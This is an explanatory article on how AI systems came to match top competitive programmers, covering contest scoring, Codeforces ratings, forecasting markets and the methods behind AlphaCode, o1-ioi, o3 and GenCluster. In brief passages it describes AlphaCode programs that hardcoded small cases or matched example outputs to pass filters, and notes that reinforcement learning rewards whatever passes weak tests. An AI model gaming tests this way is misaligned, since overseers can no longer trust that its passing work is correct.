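# Forecasts of AI performance in competitive programming

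## What do programming contests measure, and how is an AI ranked in them?

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit, and a judging system runs each program on tests the entrants cannot see. School students compete each year at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and university teams at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The website Codeforces holds rounds about once a week that anyone with an account can enter. AI developers took an interest in these contests because the grading is largely objective and many humans have attempted the same problems under the same time limits. From 2021 on, users of forecasting sites, traders on prediction markets, contestants and AI researchers gave dates and probabilities for when an AI would match the best human contestants. Their forecasting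 questions were often worded similarly but concerned quite different achievements.

### What a problem asks for

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces problems, reprints a short example problem. The program receives a word in lowercase letters. It must copy the letter at one position to another position, or to the same position (which changes nothing), exactly once, so that the resulting word has as few distinct rearrangements as possible. It may print any word that achieves this, and it has one second and 256 megabytes of memory.

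The number of distinct rearrangements of an n-letter word is n! divided by the product of the factorials of its letter counts. Changing one x into a y therefore multiplies that number by c(x)/(c(y)+1), where c(x) and c(y) are how many times each letter occurs before the change. The solution follows from this ratio, since the best move is to replace the rarest letter with the most common one. "Banana" has 60 rearrangements; changing its b to an a leaves 15, while changing an n to an a leaves 30.

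Once a contestant sees the rule, the code takes a dozen lines. A contestant who misses it can try every pair of positions, which works for ten letters, but 200,000 letters would mean 40 billion pairs, far too many to check in one second. Problem setters design their hidden tests to catch slow programs and forgotten cases, such as a word made of a single repeated letter in this problem. Because several answers may be right, the judge also needs a program to check them. Quan and colleagues found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed such a program.

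Harder problems combine several algorithmic ideas. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, so a competitor rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a 2000-rated problem they haven't seen before. Contests measure how well and how fast someone finds a correct, efficient algorithm for a short, fully specified problem. Contestants don't have to work in a large existing codebase or decide what is worth building.

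### The contests and their scoring

Under the IOI's 2026 rules, contestants have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. Problems are divided into subtasks, many of which restrict the input so that a slow but correct program can still earn points. A subtask's score is normally the lowest score among its tests, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask across up to 50 submissions per problem. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 and 10 on two subtasks, a second earns 0 and 40, and the contestant ends with 70. About the top twelfth of contestants win gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026).

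At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, with no partial credit, and ties go to the team with fewer penalty minutes. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its acceptance, plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt at it. Under the 2026 rules, the top four teams win gold, the next six silver and the next ten bronze. In 2025, Ficek and colleagues report, silver ended at eighth place and bronze at twelfth. The 2025 standings kept by the contest archive CPHOF show that Tsinghua and Peking universities each solved nine of the 12 problems. Tsinghua won gold with 865 penalty minutes and Peking won silver with 887, a difference of about the penalty for one rejected attempt.

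A Codeforces round usually lasts about two hours and admits people by rating. Division 1, the hardest, requires a rating of at least 1900, and Division 4 takes those up to 1400. Faster solutions earn more points. In the scoring table that Codeforces published, a 500-point problem loses 2 points a minute and a 2,000-point problem loses 8, but neither falls below 30% of its full value. The Codeforces user djm03178 explains that the judge runs only a partial set of tests, called "pretests", during the round, while entrants can "hack" a rival's program by building an input that breaks it. Full testing comes after the round, so a solution that passed the pretests can still lose its points.

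The Japanese site AtCoder invites 12 contestants to each of the two divisions of its yearly World Tour Finals, based on their results in the previous year's contests. The algorithm division resembles the contests above. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* set five problems worth 900 to 2,500 points and broke ties by elapsed time, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. The heuristic division sets a single problem whose best possible answer is very hard to find, and contestants compete for the highest-ranked score. They had ten hours in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* and two days in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, which decided the final result on inputs that had not been used in the provisional ranking. Because the two divisions set different kinds of problems, an AI's win in one does not show that it could win the other.

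### The Codeforces rating

Most early comparisons between AI and people used the Codeforces rating, which adapts the Elo system of chess to contests with many entrants. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, the estimated probability that A places above B in a round is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

In the Codeforces rating system, the chance that one entrant places above another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Mike Mirzayanov, who created the site, gives rough values in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). The stronger entrant places higher about 75% of the time with a 200-point lead and about 90% of the time with a 400-point lead.

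The lower-rated entrant's chance of finishing ahead falls steeply as the rating gap grows. OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, a reasoning model (a language model that reinforcement learning has trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers). A human rated 3985, close to the 4009 that the Belarusian competitor Gennady Korotkevich reached in August 2024, would be 1,258 points higher. Dividing that gap by 400 gives 3.145, and 10 to that power is about 1,396, so o3 should finish ahead about once in 1,400 meetings. Because this figure is extrapolated from a curve, it is probably best read as "almost never".

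After each round, the site compares each entrant's actual place with their expected place, which is one plus the sum, over everyone else, of the probability that the other person does better. Before one 2015 round, according to Mirzayanov's figures, Korotkevich, then rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and Petr Mitrichev, rated 3029, had one of about 10.7. The system takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have predicted that place, and moves the entrant's rating halfway to it, before a small correction against inflation. If Mitrichev had come third, the geometric mean would have been √(10.7 × 3), or about 5.7. Because one strong finish moves a rating only part of the way, a high rating takes several.

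### Rating a model that has no account

Models cannot ordinarily earn a rating like this. Mirzayanov's *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) limited AI use in rated rounds, and AtCoder generally prohibits generative AI during its regular algorithm contests. Exceptions are made by invitation, as in the exhibition matches against an OpenAI agent at AtCoder's 2026 finals. Those are live runs, in which the AI works during the contest or before its problems are public. Most published AI ratings instead come from retrospective runs on past contests. In these runs, the problems or their solutions may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers try to limit this risk by choosing contests held after the training cut-off.

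Quan and colleagues took 54 contests from May to November 2024 and had a bot submit each model's programs to Codeforces itself. Every model got up to eight attempts per problem. Failed attempts cost points as they would for a person, but the researchers assumed that every submission arrived within the first minute. They placed the resulting score in the human standings to get a rank m, then solved for the rating r at which

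m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400)),

where the sum runs over all the human entrants and ri is each one's rating. The average over contests is the model's rating.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) instead used 12 contests at Division 1 level from December 2023 to August 2024. It allowed ten submissions per problem, which for o3 were chosen from 1,162 candidate programs. For each problem the model solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. It then found the single rating that best fitted the model's ranks across all the contests, which was 2724 for o3.

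These choices affect the rating. Under the Codeforces scoring table, solving a 2,000-point problem in the first minute earns 472 points more than solving it after an hour, a difference nearly as large as the value of an entire easy problem. OpenAI made the more cautious assumption that o3 worked at human speed, and says that using its real thinking time on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. But OpenAI also tested all ten submissions against the full test set, while a human sees only pretest results during the round. OpenAI argues that Division 1 pretests are usually strong and that o3 seldom needed many attempts. That seems fair, though o3 still had a small advantage.

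Ratings are also noisy. Quan and colleagues averaged over 54 contests and still had a standard deviation of around 50 points. If o3's results varied as much from contest to contest, the standard deviation over 12 contests would be around 106 points. The difference between 2724 and 2727 is not meaningful, and even a difference of 50 points would not be.

Rating entrants with a single number also means assuming that those who can solve hard problems can solve easier ones. This is roughly true of people, but in OpenAI's own simulation, o3 solved a problem rated 3400 and failed one rated 2000. Two entrants with the same rating may be good at rather different things.

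Announcements often converted ratings into percentiles, which barely distinguish top competitors from one another. In Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users from November 2024, the median rating is 1073, the 90th percentile is 1603, the 99th is 2157, and the highest rating is 4009. The top 1% of users spans 1,852 points, more than the range from the 1st percentile to the 99th. By the Elo formula, someone at the 99th percentile would place above the leader about once in 43,000 rounds. OpenAI put o3 at the 99.8th percentile and, in the same paper, judged that the very best humans "remain much stronger".

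The percentile also depends on which contestants are counted. OpenAI put its older model GPT-4o, with a rating of 808, at the 11th percentile, but the same rating falls at the 31st percentile in Quan and colleagues' table.

### A medal, a win and the top rating

"AI beats humans at competitive programming" can describe at least three events, and forecasters mixed them up constantly.

The lowest bar is a medal. A gold medal at the IOI means finishing in about the top twelfth of a field of school students, and at the ICPC it means finishing in the top four teams. An AI is not an official contestant, so its "gold" usually means a score above the cutoff, though people have argued over what else it should require. Winning a contest is much harder. At IOI 2026, according to Ficek and colleagues, gold required 361.12 points and the best human scored 498.27. At the 2025 ICPC finals, nine solved problems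 were enough for gold, and the champions solved 11.

The highest rating on Codeforces is a different kind of bar because it rewards consistency against an open field that includes adults who have competed for decades. Luck can decide a single contest, so an entrant rated 200 points below the leader still finishes ahead of that leader in about one round in four, but luck averages out over dozens of rounds. If a forecasting question requires an AI to hold the top rating, it may not resolve until Codeforces allows the AI an account, however strong the AI is. A question that accepts a laboratory's estimate instead relies on all the assumptions about speed and attempts described above.

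### How forecasters answer, and how to score them

The meaning of a forecast depends on the question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how and when it is settled. In a date question on the forecasting site Metaculus, users forecast when something will first happen. Each user spreads probability over a range of dates, usually with some left over for "later than all of these". The site combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When people quote "2028" from such a question, they generally mean the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance. The spread around that date can be many years wide, but people tend to leave it out when they repeat the forecast.

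Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Most of its questions have a yes-or-no answer and a deadline. Traders buy shares in an outcome, and each share pays one unit if that outcome occurs. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely will buy "yes" at a price of 0.40 and push the price up, so the price can be read as the traders' probability. This estimate is less reliable when few people trade.

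The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 20% to something that then happened scores 0.64, while one who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Date forecasts need a different rule, which gives better scores for putting more probability near the actual date.

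## What did forecasters expect before reasoning models appeared?

Until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, users of forecasting sites generally expected AI to become a strong contestant within a few years, while many contestants thought it would take decades. Hardly anyone gave a date for AI beating the best human. Most recorded forecasts are about a benchmark score, an IOI gold medal or a win in a single Codeforces round, which differ a lot in difficulty.

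### Benchmark scores

The oldest of these questions, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems* (2021), opened on 18 June 2021 and required the AI to succeed "on its first try". The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of problems collected from public websites and sorted by difficulty. In mid-2023 the community prediction was 2027, according to *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) by machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt thought that a system scoring 80% would be better than all but the very best humans. That seems generous to the AI, because the benchmark doesn't time the solver and a model may have seen solutions to these old problems during training.

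In March 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was still 2027, with 139 forecasters and half of the probability between 2025 and 2029. The median had not changed for almost two years, so the expected wait had shrunk from about four years to about two. On a related question about the best first-try accuracy on the introductory APPS problems between 2022 and 2025, the forecast in March 2025 was 91.6%.

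In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet on seven milestones, including a household robot, a mathematics medal and the same 80% threshold on APPS. An APPS problem counted as solved only if the model's single answer passed every test. They offered even odds that at most one of the seven milestones would be reached before 2026. For 2030 they wanted three-to-one odds in their own favour, so the bet was worthwhile for them if they thought they had more than a 25% chance of winning. The offer therefore showed less doubt than it seemed to, as several readers complained.

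The person whose post had provoked them replied that only two of the milestones seemed likely: the APPS score and one on a set of exam questions. Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, and Barnett wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that the pair were "making quite poor predictions". Because they conceded the bet as a whole, their concessions are not evidence that any model had reached 80% on APPS.

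Some markets had too few traders to be of much use. Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* was about DeepMind's CodeContests dataset. A model could generate unlimited candidate programs but submit at most ten per problem. In February 2025, the market's seven traders gave 2025 the highest probability, 25%, and still gave 5% to "before 2023".

### Medals and wins

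Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* opened on 13 September 2022. The AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the most recent IOI, within a contestant's limits on time and submissions. It could not use the internet or have trained on the problems, but it could use any amount of computation. Only 42 people gave forecasts. Their last median before Metaculus settled the question in February 2025 was 28 November 2025, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from March 2025 to December 2026. By February 2025, forecasters had several months of results from reasoning models, so this median is a poor guide to what they expected in 2022.

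Manifold is a better source for the earlier period. Its market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* adopted the Metaculus rules, set a deadline at the end of 2024 and attracted 245 traders. At first the rules also required developers to publish the AI before the olympiad. The market's creator replaced this condition with a ban on training on any data from the olympiad, and offered to compensate anyone who had already traded. An AI could therefore attempt the September 2024 problems as late as December and still count.

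The price was about 40% at one point in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It did not always move because of evidence. One trader said they had caused an earlier spike because they had just discovered the market and had "strong opinions". Someone later bought "yes" at 12%. In September 2024, the price was 29% on Manifold's separate cash-prize version of the market, which had only seven traders. The main market fell below 10% in November. Part of this decline was due to the passage of time, since every month without a gold medal left less time to win one.

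A much larger group forecast whether an AI would win a contest outright. RyanBeck (2024) posted the question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024*, on Metaculus on 1 January 2024, and 489 people answered. It was part of Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), a forecasting tournament with $2,500 in prizes. The organisers scored contestants on the forecasts they held on 21 January and hid the community prediction until 1 February, so entrants could not copy it.

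The Metaculus community's score is more informative than its final prediction of 0.8%, the figure people usually quote. The score averages over the life of the question, whereas the final prediction came at the end of December, when forecasters could already see that no AI had won. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A score of s corresponds to a probability of 2^(s/100 − 1) on the right answer. The community scored 89.8, which corresponds to 93% on "no", so its average probability of an AI win was at most about 7%.

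A 40% chance of IOI gold is consistent with a chance of a few percent for a Codeforces win, because winning a round is much harder than earning a medal.

Expert surveys add little, since the relevant 2023 forecast was about ordinary programming. According to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, AI experts predicted that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until 2025, though it probably already could when they answered.

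### The evidence they had

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. The system generated a large number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted at most ten of the rest. GeekWire reported that its average rank in simulated Codeforces contests was in the top 54.3%, so it finished ahead of about 46% of entrants. Forecasters usually rounded this up to "the median competitor". Contestants on Codeforces described its rating as about 1300.

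AlphaCode's result surprised Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2022), he wrote that he had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require entrants to invent an algorithm as well as implement it. He compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor".

GPT-4, however, seemed to show little improvement. In March 2023 OpenAI reported Codeforces ratings of 392 for GPT-4 and 260 for GPT-3.5, both below the 5th percentile. On the IOI market at Manifold, the trader jonsimon called the lack of improvement a "definite reason to update towards No". Another trader, who was aiming for a price of 50%, replied that language models often improve suddenly at a task, so the next large model might be very strong, especially with some extra training on contest problems.

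jonsimon's inference was weaker than it looked. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, while DeepMind had trained AlphaCode for contests and chosen its submissions from a huge pool of candidates. A low score for GPT-4 was evidence about what a general model could do without that machinery, and the rules of the IOI market allowed developers as much machinery as they could afford. Steinhardt also noted that GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on newly posted problems from LeetCode, a site that people use to practise for job interviews. Its weakness appeared on the harder Codeforces problems.

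In December 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaCode 2, the successor to AlphaCode. According to the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*, the developers generated a million candidate programs for each of 77 problems and submitted up to ten of them. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The developers estimated that it would rank at the 85th percentile of entrants, between the Codeforces titles of Expert and Candidate Master. Some contestants were unconvinced. A commenter on Codeforces argued that AlphaCode 2 must have had prior access to a solution to the problem shown in its promotional video, which was rated 3200. The developers answered that they had kept the problem and its solutions out of the training data.

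The boundary between Expert and Candidate Master is a rating of 1900, but the 90th percentile in Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users is 1603. Entrants in the chosen contests may have been stronger than users as a whole, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a forecaster at the end of 2023 could have defended any rating from about 1600 to 1900.

The choice of rating greatly affects the forecast. If AlphaCode was at 1300 in February 2022 and AlphaCode 2 was at 1900 in December 2023, the rating rose by 600 points in 22 months, and a straight line reaches 4000, roughly the level of the best human, in 2030. If AlphaCode 2 was at 1600, the same method gives 2038. The method is crude because it uses only two points, which came from different contests. But even someone who believed every published number and assumed steady progress could have forecast a wait of either six or fifteen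 years.

### Why the wait might be long

On the day of the AlphaCode announcement, the Codeforces user Una_Shem started a thread asking whether a match between AI and "tourist", Korotkevich's username, was near. In a reply with 273 net upvotes, one commenter doubted that an AI would consistently solve much harder problems "any time soon (in the next ~20 years at least)". Other commenters ruled out an AI victory over Korotkevich for about ten years, or for the rest of the century.

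The upvotes on the 20-year comment don't measure how likely voters thought its forecast was. Some were surely for its closing wish that AI would turn out to be good at geometry, so that contests could drop geometry problems. The comment was also about solving harder problems consistently, which is a lower bar than beating Korotkevich. Even so, it is the clearest sign of what contestants found plausible in early 2022.

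AlphaCode's failures on hard problems gave forecasters reasons for their expectations. One contestant who went through its attempts at problems rated above 2000 found a program that hardcoded the small cases and did something apparently random for all the others, and another that turned the statement directly into code that was far too slow. A second commenter attributed the odd programs to the filtering step, because when no candidate contains a sensible idea, the only ones that pass are those that happen to reproduce the example output. If that is right, AlphaCode was not close to solving the hard problems, and more samples of the same kind would not have helped much.

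Yujia Li, one of AlphaCode's developers, was just as cautious. In December 2022 he told GeekWire that there was "a massive gap" between AlphaCode, which solved about 30% of problems within ten submissions, and top programmers, who solve over 90% in one. He gave no date for closing the gap, but added that the remaining problems were significantly harder. That is a good reason to doubt any straight-line forecast of solve rates, because each further percentage point may be harder to gain than the one before.

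Commenters in the 2022 thread saw no way to generate unlimited training data for programming contests. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could play as many practice games against itself as it needed, but the programming model learned from solutions that people had written, and few of these used advanced techniques. One contestant guessed that fewer than 1,000 solutions on Codeforces used link-cut trees, a data structure for graphs that change over time, and pointed out that people wrote them in very different styles. A trader on Manifold similarly argued for betting against IOI gold, saying that AI had become superhuman only in closed games with unlimited self-play and that programming "doesn't really fall into that category".

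Other sceptics accepted that brute force might win contests but did not want to count it. The creator of Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems* wrote in 2024 that AI could retrieve known ideas but could not search complex spaces to find new ones. The market used Codeforces ratings and limited the AI to $80 of computing per contest, because a system that sampled as heavily as AlphaCode might amount to a large team of humans. The IOI questions had no such limit, so an AI could have met their criteria years before it met this market's.

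Mirzayanov told ITMO News, in *Problem-solving algorithm*, that machines would not replace humans on more complex programming tasks, especially in industry. He thought contests suited AI research unusually well because they offer formally stated tasks, worked examples and automatic grading. His prediction was about jobs, and these features of contests are, if anything, a reason to expect fast progress in them.

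In January 2024, the Codeforces user silxi asked which of four achievements would be hardest for an AI: winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, winning gold at the IOI, winning a Codeforces round for all divisions, or writing a well-received round. One commenter proposed adding the ICPC World Finals. Another was "pretty sure" that contest ability would not carry over to research, because models only reproduce ideas similar to those in their data, and a topic with enough data to train on is by definition not new. Someone replied that if training on enough data could solve hard contest problems, AI would already be solving them, so a system that did solve them would have to be doing something more. Nobody in the discussion predicted when any of the four would happen.

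In 2022, armandillo asked Codeforces users when they expected human-level AI. The most upvoted reply was that skill at contests does not make anyone a good forecaster of AI, and that predictions that ignored scaling laws (the measured relationships between a model's size, data and performance) "might as well be noise". That is a little harsh, since contestants knew better than anyone what made the hard problems hard, but they had less insight into how quickly training methods might change.

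### Why it might be short

Steinhardt made the most careful argument that language models would soon be superhuman at coding. He thought people tend to underestimate fast-moving fields because they start from the best current system and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. He preferred to measure the rate of past progress, extend it, and then adjust for reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up. On APPS, the best result had risen from AlphaCode's 7.8% to 25.5% for Parsel, a system that splits a problem into smaller functions. Three more gains of that size would bring the score to about 79%. His median forecast was that large language models would be superhuman at coding by 2030, and he saw no strong reason for progress to level off at or below the human level.

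His method doesn't answer Li's objection, because solve rates could flatten once only the hard problems remain. But unlike the 20-year comment on Codeforces, it gives a rate that later results can confirm or refute.

Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also expected "rapid iteration and improvements" when GeekWire asked him about AlphaCode in December 2022, but he didn't give a date or a performance level.

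Some contestants reached a similar view from experience. A commenter in the thread that Una_Shem started, who had once hoped to become a professional Go player but gave up after AlphaGo, recalled that no good Go player had given AlphaGo any chance against Lee Sedol. AlphaCode's solutions to easy problems already made correct use of binary search, bit operations and the factors of a number. The commenter saw "no strong barrier" to its learning harder techniques in the same way, though inventing new algorithms would be a different problem. The obvious weakness of the analogy with Go is the lack of self-play, but the comment is a fair warning about experts who judge a system by its first public results.

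The same thread contained a possible answer to the problem of training data. A commenter who disclaimed any expertise in machine learning wondered what would happen if DeepMind had access to the private programs that problem setters use to generate tests. Developers could then train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for programs that pass the tests. The model would not need to play against itself or see more human solutions, because the tests could grade as many of its own attempts as the developers had the computing power to run. The comment received 114 net upvotes.

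## How did AI systems learn to solve contest problems?

A commenter on Codeforces imagined rewarding a model for programs that pass tests, which is close to the method that later took AI to gold-medal level. That method first produced strong contest results in September 2024. Until then, forecasters could base their predictions only on AlphaCode's approach.

### Guessing and filtering

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) fully describes how AlphaCode worked. DeepMind first trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, and then on about 13,000 contest problems with hundreds of human solutions each. Many of these solutions were wrong. The developers labelled each one correct or incorrect, which let them later ask the model for a correct one.

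AlphaCode then wrote up to a million programs for each new problem. To vary them, the developers had it write half in Python and half in C++, and gave it random hints about the problem's difficulty and the technique required. In a test on a smaller version of the model, random hints that changed from program to program worked at least as well as accurate ones.

Filtering on the example tests removed more than 99% of these programs, but thousands could still remain. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system clustered programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Programs in large clusters seemed most likely to be correct, because correct programs tend to behave alike despite the many ways a program can be wrong.

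AlphaCode achieved an estimated rating of 1238 in ten simulated Codeforces contests, a little below the 1300 that contestants mentioned. Li and colleagues found no sign that it copied the core logic of its solutions from the training data. However, it had trouble interpreting problem statements. When they simplified some of these statements, the share of correct programs rose from 3.0% to 15.7%.

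Improving AlphaCode's results also took far more computing. On problems kept out of training, the best version solved 21.0% when it wrote 1,000 programs for each and 34.2% when it wrote a million, so each tenfold increase added about 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, AlphaCode would have needed roughly 5 × 10^18 programs per problem to solve 90%, the level that Yujia Li attributed to top programmers. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the measured gains shrank slightly as the number of programs grew. Training the model and generating programs already took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days of computing (one petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations). Li and colleagues noted that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could replace a vast number of extra programs.

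According to the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*, Google DeepMind replaced the original AlphaCode model with several versions of Gemini Pro, its general-purpose language model, and trained them on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human-written programs. It also trained another copy of Gemini Pro to estimate how likely a program was to be correct. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters of programs and submitted the program with the highest estimate from each.

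With about 100 programs per problem, AlphaCode 2 did as well as AlphaCode had with a million. But going from 100 programs to a million raised AlphaCode 2's solve rate only from about 25% to 43%, or 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. The better model gave the system a much higher starting point, but further gains still took about the same increase in sampling as before. The developers acknowledged that AlphaCode 2 was too costly to operate at scale.

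### Learning from tests

Both versions of AlphaCode learned to program mainly from human solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems itself, and the training algorithm adjusts it according to the results. OpenAI has only outlined its procedure, but Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA explain a widely used version in detail.

The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, each consisting of a long chain of thought followed by a program. The program is run on the tests, and the attempt scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each attempt's score with the average of the other 15. If four attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each failure gets 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. After some rescaling, the algorithm makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. Any habits that tend to produce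 passing programs become more common, so nobody has to show the model how to reason about the problem.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts if all of them fail or all succeed. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, which may partly explain why it required stronger language models.

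Reinforcement learning also depends on good tests, because a model will learn to write whatever passes. Li and colleagues had already found that the tests in public datasets were poor. They checked by hand one solution to each of 50 APPS problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved, and found that 60% were wrong. This casts doubt on the early APPS scores that forecasters extrapolated. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems but used only 3,219 for reinforcement learning, after filtering for reliable tests and dropping problems that took too long to grade. Good tests matter more for reinforcement learning than the advanced human solutions whose scarcity had worried contestants in 2022.

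### o1 at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI also trained o1 to run code, so it could test a draft and fix it before answering.

In OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, an early version of o1 called o1-preview had 1258, and o1 had 1673. A general-purpose model had thus matched AlphaCode's rating without AlphaCode's system of filters and clusters, and further training had raised the rating by more than 400 points.

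The effect of thinking time is easiest to see in a smaller model, o3-mini. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024), which covers OpenAI's announcement of o3 that December, includes a chart that shows o3-mini's ratings as 1697, 1997 and 2073 at low, medium and high effort. The chart also shows o1 at 1891, 218 points above the September figure, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it further since then.

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI built a special version called o1-ioi. It continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and then added a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* sets out the steps:

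1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. An input counted if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
3. The system ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and clustered the ones with identical outputs.
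4. It ranked the clusters by a learned estimate of correctness, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from previous olympiads.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could discard programs for a harder one that disagreed with the accepted solution.

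o1-ioi attempted the problems live, under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Since about half of the contestants receive medals, it narrowly missed a bronze. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average.

With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold line of about 360. No contestant could have done this, because the method relies on the official grader to find the good programs. But the result shows that o1-ioi had written enough good programs for a gold medal, and that it scored about 149 points lower with its selection procedure because the procedure failed to pick them out.

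The Codeforces results also made selection look more important than training. The extra reinforcement learning raised the rating from 1673 to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the example tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Selection added 407 points, about three times as much as the training. At the end of 2024, it was reasonable to expect further progress to depend on engineers designing better selection procedures for contests.

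### What o3 did without

o3 reached gold level on the same olympiad with a much simpler procedure. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, generated 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. It scored 395.64. This was a retrospective run, but the olympiad took place after the training cut-off, and OpenAI searched the training data for the problems and did not find them. On Codeforces, an earlier version of o3 reached 2724, which was 510 points above o1-ioi.

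OpenAI reports that o3 learned during training to check its own solutions. When a solution was hard to verify, the model often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then ran both on small random inputs and compared the outputs. Human contestants use the same technique. Engineers had built a comparable check around o1-ioi, whereas o3 did it as part of its reasoning.

This changed what forecasters should have extrapolated. AlphaCode's results suggested that each small gain would require ten times as many samples, and o1-ioi's suggested that people would have to keep designing tricks for each type of contest. If a model can learn the tricks itself, developers can make progress through more training, which should also help with other tasks that a computer can check. OpenAI seems to have kept to this approach. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said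 that the company's gold-level result at the 2025 IOI came from a general-purpose reasoning model.

o3 still wrote far more programs than it could submit. For its Codeforces rating, a learned scoring function, rather than rules written by people, chose which of its 1,162 programs per problem to submit. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included one of them about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. Summed over all 102 problems, OpenAI's figures imply that o3 would have solved about 62 with random picks, compared with the 73 it solved with the scoring function.

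The comparison with o1-ioi also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the version of o3 that attempted the olympiad had newer training data as well as more training. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with the old selection procedure. The result shows that a strong enough model can win gold without the procedure, but the procedure might still have raised o3's score.

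### Gold with open models

For weaker models, selecting the right programs still made the difference between a lesser medal and gold. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, had the model write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI and clustered them by behaviour. One program from each cluster then played ten matches against programs from other clusters, and the same model judged which program in each match was more likely to be correct. The system submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins.

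In this retrospective run GenCluster scored 446.75, above the gold line of 438.3. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing 50 programs per problem from the same pool:

| Method of choosing programs | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament between random programs from each cluster | 406.49 |
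| Tournament between the programs with the longest reasoning in each cluster | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's preference for large clusters did no better than chance here. Correct programs are rare on very hard problems, so the programs in the largest cluster usually share the same mistake. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, essentially OpenAI's rule for o3 at the olympiad, did worse than chance. Therefore, o3 probably achieved its gold-level score because its pool contained so many good programs that a crude rule was enough.

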